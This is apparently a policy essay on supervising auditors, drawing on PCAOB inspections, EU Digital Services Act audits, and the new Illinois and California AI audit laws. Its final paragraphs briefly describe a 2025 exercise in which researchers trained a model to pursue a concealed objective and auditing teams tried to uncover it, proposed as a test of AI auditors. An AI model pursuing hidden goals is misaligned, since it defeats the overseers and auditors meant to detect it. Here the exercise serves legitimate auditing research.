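Researchers have compared how investors reacted to companies' earnings news before and after the new oversight began. The starting date varied with a company's financial year, its auditor and the order of the inspections, which helps to separate the effect of oversight from other changes. Investors reacted more strongly after oversight began, which suggests that they found the accounts more credible. They could have been wrong, so this is better evidence of investors' trust than of the accounts' accuracy.

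A study by Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) comes closer to measuring the audits themselves. Some countries let PCAOB inspectors visit local auditors of companies listed in America, while others, including China, did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more candid, although the countries may have changed in other ways at the same time.

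The inspection results are harder to interpret. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share has gone up and down:

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

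Smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB reported that, across all the firms it inspected, the share of reviewed audits that auditors had signed without enough evidence fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms* reported a rate of 52% for eight mid-sized American firms in 2024. The problem was still common after more than twenty years of inspections.

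The PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were materially misstated, so these figures don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body with an interest in how the results are read, adds that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas. The results may therefore not be typical of a firm's work or comparable from year to year.

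Firms can also improve their inspection results without improving their audits. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff who obtained confidential lists of audits due for inspection, and its staff improved some of the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. An inspector who sees a good file after such a warning can infer little about the firm's other files.

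### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the new Illinois audits of AI developers with those under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Under the DSA, auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. They can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before the audit, and they must promise not to in the 12 months after it. But they can do unrelated work for the platform. EY did the first DSA audits of both Google's and Meta's services, and it also audits both companies' accounts. So EY stood to lose more than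 the platform audit fee if it offended either client.

Many of the first audit reports under the EU's rules, published in late 2024, reached a negative overall opinion. Failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. When many platforms fail, failing is not very embarrassing, so an auditor can report it without much risk of losing the client. The negative opinions are therefore only weak evidence against the theory that paid auditors always please their clients. Readers learn more from the findings on each obligation.

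Auditors complained that the law gave them few benchmarks. It requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, through effective measures, but doesn't define how much reduction is enough. So auditors often relied on the platform's own interpretation of its duties. Critics object that such audits check whether a company did what it said it would, not whether its users became any safer. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the most controversial.

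Before the DSA passed, the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2021) warned of "audit capture", because a few very large clients would have a lot of power over the firms that audited them. The law has no system for accrediting these auditors or routinely inspecting their work, so it is hard to tell whether capture has happened. The Commission does receive unredacted audit reports, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but it had opened the investigation before any platform had published an audit.

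### The Illinois and California laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is now law and makes AI developers buy audits. Two California bills, whose texts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), deal with the auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million; annually from 2028 | Anyone who volunteers | Requires no audits, but covers those that assess controls needed to comply with state law |
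| Who may audit | Any competent third party with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety | "Independent verification organisations" designated by the state, which must set its criteria by 2028 | From 2029, only auditors on a state register |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on the result | Pay at market rates, not dependent on the result; no operational dependence on the client | No interest likely to impair judgement, no auditing one's own work and no job talks during the audit |
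| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No duty to publish assessments; verifiers report yearly on their methods and changes in funding | The report goes to the client; the state publishes the auditor's details |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for the developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

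Illinois requires audits but doesn't supervise the auditors. The Act contains no penalty for a careless audit firm, though ordinary fraud law would presumably still apply if the firm lied. California does supervise auditors, but audits there are voluntary.

The Illinois audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means writing a safety framework, following it and disclosing certain facts. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, explain any material deviations, list its own conflicts of interest and sign the report. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict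 note-taking, but this does less damage than withholding them would.

The company redacts the published report itself, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The Act entitles state officials only to this redacted version, whereas the DSA gives the Commission the full text. The penalties are also small. A developer with $500 million in revenue would risk at most 0.2% of it by skipping its first audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so an injured person can't bring a case under it if the state chooses not to.

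California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts. An auditor can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The auditor must keep its records for ten years and may not punish employees who report its misconduct to the state. An earlier draft would also have barred people from taking a job with a client for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans job talks only while a person is working on the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends.

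Registration is also weaker than accreditation. Auditors have to describe their standards and procedures, but the register will display a notice that inclusion isn't an endorsement by the state. The responsible agency may investigate complaints, but the Act doesn't require it to inspect audits routinely. There may be nobody outside the audit who knows enough to complain, especially when only the client receives the report.

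### The dispute over private verifiers

The first AI version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models against safety plans that the bodies wrote themselves. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft softened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

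The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, as the bill's source. Supporters can make a good case for private verifiers. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and their rules take years to change. Several licensed bodies could try different methods and update them as models change, while the state kept the power to remove bodies that did poor work. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, presents it as a voluntary, flexible framework that California needs because Washington is unable or unwilling to assess AI's risks. Supporters of the liability shield could add that companies won't volunteer for a demanding evaluation unless they gain something by passing.

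Opponents' best argument is that the shield would have made lenient verifiers extremely valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over several years, and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is then worth $25 million, and the developer can choose the verifier most likely to grant it. Anyone the model injured would have to rebut an expert opinion that the defendant had paid for, probably without seeing the evidence behind it. Verifiers who wrote their own safety plans would also be making public policy without answering to voters.

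The final law mostly removes this danger, but it also removes most of the reward for volunteering. A company might still want an assessment to show to a jury, an insurer or a large customer, but it's unclear how many will. An assessment would be worth more to everyone if the state checked the verifiers' work. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to do some of this. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The law that passed leaves the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law allows other groups to join but doesn't require anyone from the affected public.

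### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

A single word such as "audited" can describe a week of testing or a year inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | When it would be possible |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company | Already the best of current practice in January 2026; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
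| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Larkfield's test of an old model on 60 hacking exercises would be AAL-1 at best, however good its statistics. METR's broad access at Anthropic, which began after Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, looks like a step towards AAL-2. The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not safety, so auditors could do a very thorough AAL-2 audit and conclude that the company is dangerous. A busy customer might easily mistake a high level for a sign of safety.

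An auditor could also exaggerate its level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want donors, insurers, investors and AI companies to fund public assessments of how good existing audits are. These assessments could start without a new law. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, though none necessarily endorses every proposal. People from the field deserve credit for wanting stricter supervision, but they would also be helping to design the body that supervises them.

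In an earlier paper, *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) also recommended an audit oversight board that would accredit auditors, but they were especially concerned with academics, journalists and civil society groups, whom companies rarely invite to do audits. They found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas outsiders investigating AI struggled to get access. Their board would help approved outsiders get it, while the PCAOB-style body would mainly make sure that firms doing formal audits do them well.

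Both functions are useful. A supervisor of hired auditors can read confidential files and notice that a firm skipped half the work. But it will probably judge audits by the harms in the agreed standards, and uninvited researchers are more likely to find a harm that the standards left out. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between racial groups for years, until outside researchers published an audit that did. One board could do both jobs if the law let it grant access as well as licences. Companies would object more strongly to that, because outsiders they didn't choose would see their secrets.

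### If the supervisor is captured

Firms can influence their supervisors, and the PCAOB may now be an example. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, asks whether the firms improved or the regulator became more lenient.

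Kramer has several reasons for suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. A law firm advised auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, an improvement that Kramer calculates luck alone would produce about once in 6,000 times. The PCAOB's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at EY. The board's report on EY was also dated two months later than Deloitte's and KPMG's, which could mean that the board was considering an objection from the firm.

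That calculation rules out luck, but not better auditing or a change in which audits were inspected. Kramer's comparison also starts in 2022, when the rate was unusually high. Thomson Reuters gives 12% for 2020, so 8% is closer to earlier rates than Kramer's comparison suggests. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* notes that the rate had declined slowly through the 2010s before it jumped.

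The PCAOB also kept finding faults outside the Big Four. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. These findings count against a general collapse in standards, but they are compatible with special treatment for the most influential firms. Kramer acknowledges that his explanation is speculative, and the evidence that could settle the matter is secret by law.

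A captured supervisor could be worse than none, because its approval might persuade people to trust audits they would otherwise doubt. Still, Kramer could notice the sudden improvement because the PCAOB has to publish results for every firm. A similar supervisor for AI auditors should publish its findings about each auditor and how many findings its board removed after an auditor objected. Former employees of an auditor should stay out of decisions about it, and the supervisor should confirm this publicly.

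Levy funding protected the PCAOB from the auditors but not from the SEC, which controls its budget. An AI supervisor would need protection from ministers as well as auditors. As with parallel tests of models, having several governments inspect the same auditors would help, and Illinois, California and the EU might eventually do this. Because duplicate inspections cost money, the authorities should share files and carry out full second inspections only on a random sample.

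### Closed markets and checklists

Accreditation can protect established firms from competition. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the state charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which an accounting firm could afford but a university group couldn't. Fees could be lower, because the state can charge less than its full costs and many more auditors may register, since the law also covers audits of ordinary AI systems.

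AB 1405 gives accountants another advantage. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's independence rules, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. It makes some sense to spare them a second set of similar rules. But the accountancy board may know little about AI, and an expert in deceptive models who isn't a licensed accountant still has to meet the law's own independence rules.

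Concentration also makes sanctions less credible. After Andersen's collapse, only four firms were large enough to audit most of the biggest companies. In 2005 American prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled with the firm for $456 million instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the four firms to three. A supervisor of AI evaluators would have the same difficulty if only one organisation could do a certain kind of test. Instead of banning the organisation, it could suspend the people responsible, or let the organisation continue under supervision while others learned the work.

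Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialities. A small biology laboratory could then qualify to test for weapons risks without showing that it understands corporate governance. Basing fees on an auditor's income would also help new entrants. Desai similarly argues that audits only the largest developers can afford would leave gaps in the rest of the market.

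The other worry is that auditors will do little beyond what the inspector checks. In corporate social responsibility audits, for example, Raji and colleagues warn that the standards are so vague that certificates can become "cheap talk". More precise standards are easier to enforce, but they also make it easier to meet every requirement and still miss a danger that nobody listed. AI changes so quickly that a detailed checklist from 2026 would be out of date long before California's register opens in 2029.

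Supervisors could reduce this problem by testing whether auditors find known faults. Medical laboratories regularly receive test samples whose correct results the organiser already knows, and AI auditors could receive a model with a hidden fault. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

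A supervisor could run such a test every year with a new planted fault and publish the results. An auditor that followed a checklist but missed the fault would have to explain why. The tests would have to resemble real audits closely, or auditors would learn to find artificial faults. They would also measure skill but not candour, because an auditor has no client to please during a test, so the supervisor would still need to read the files from real audits.
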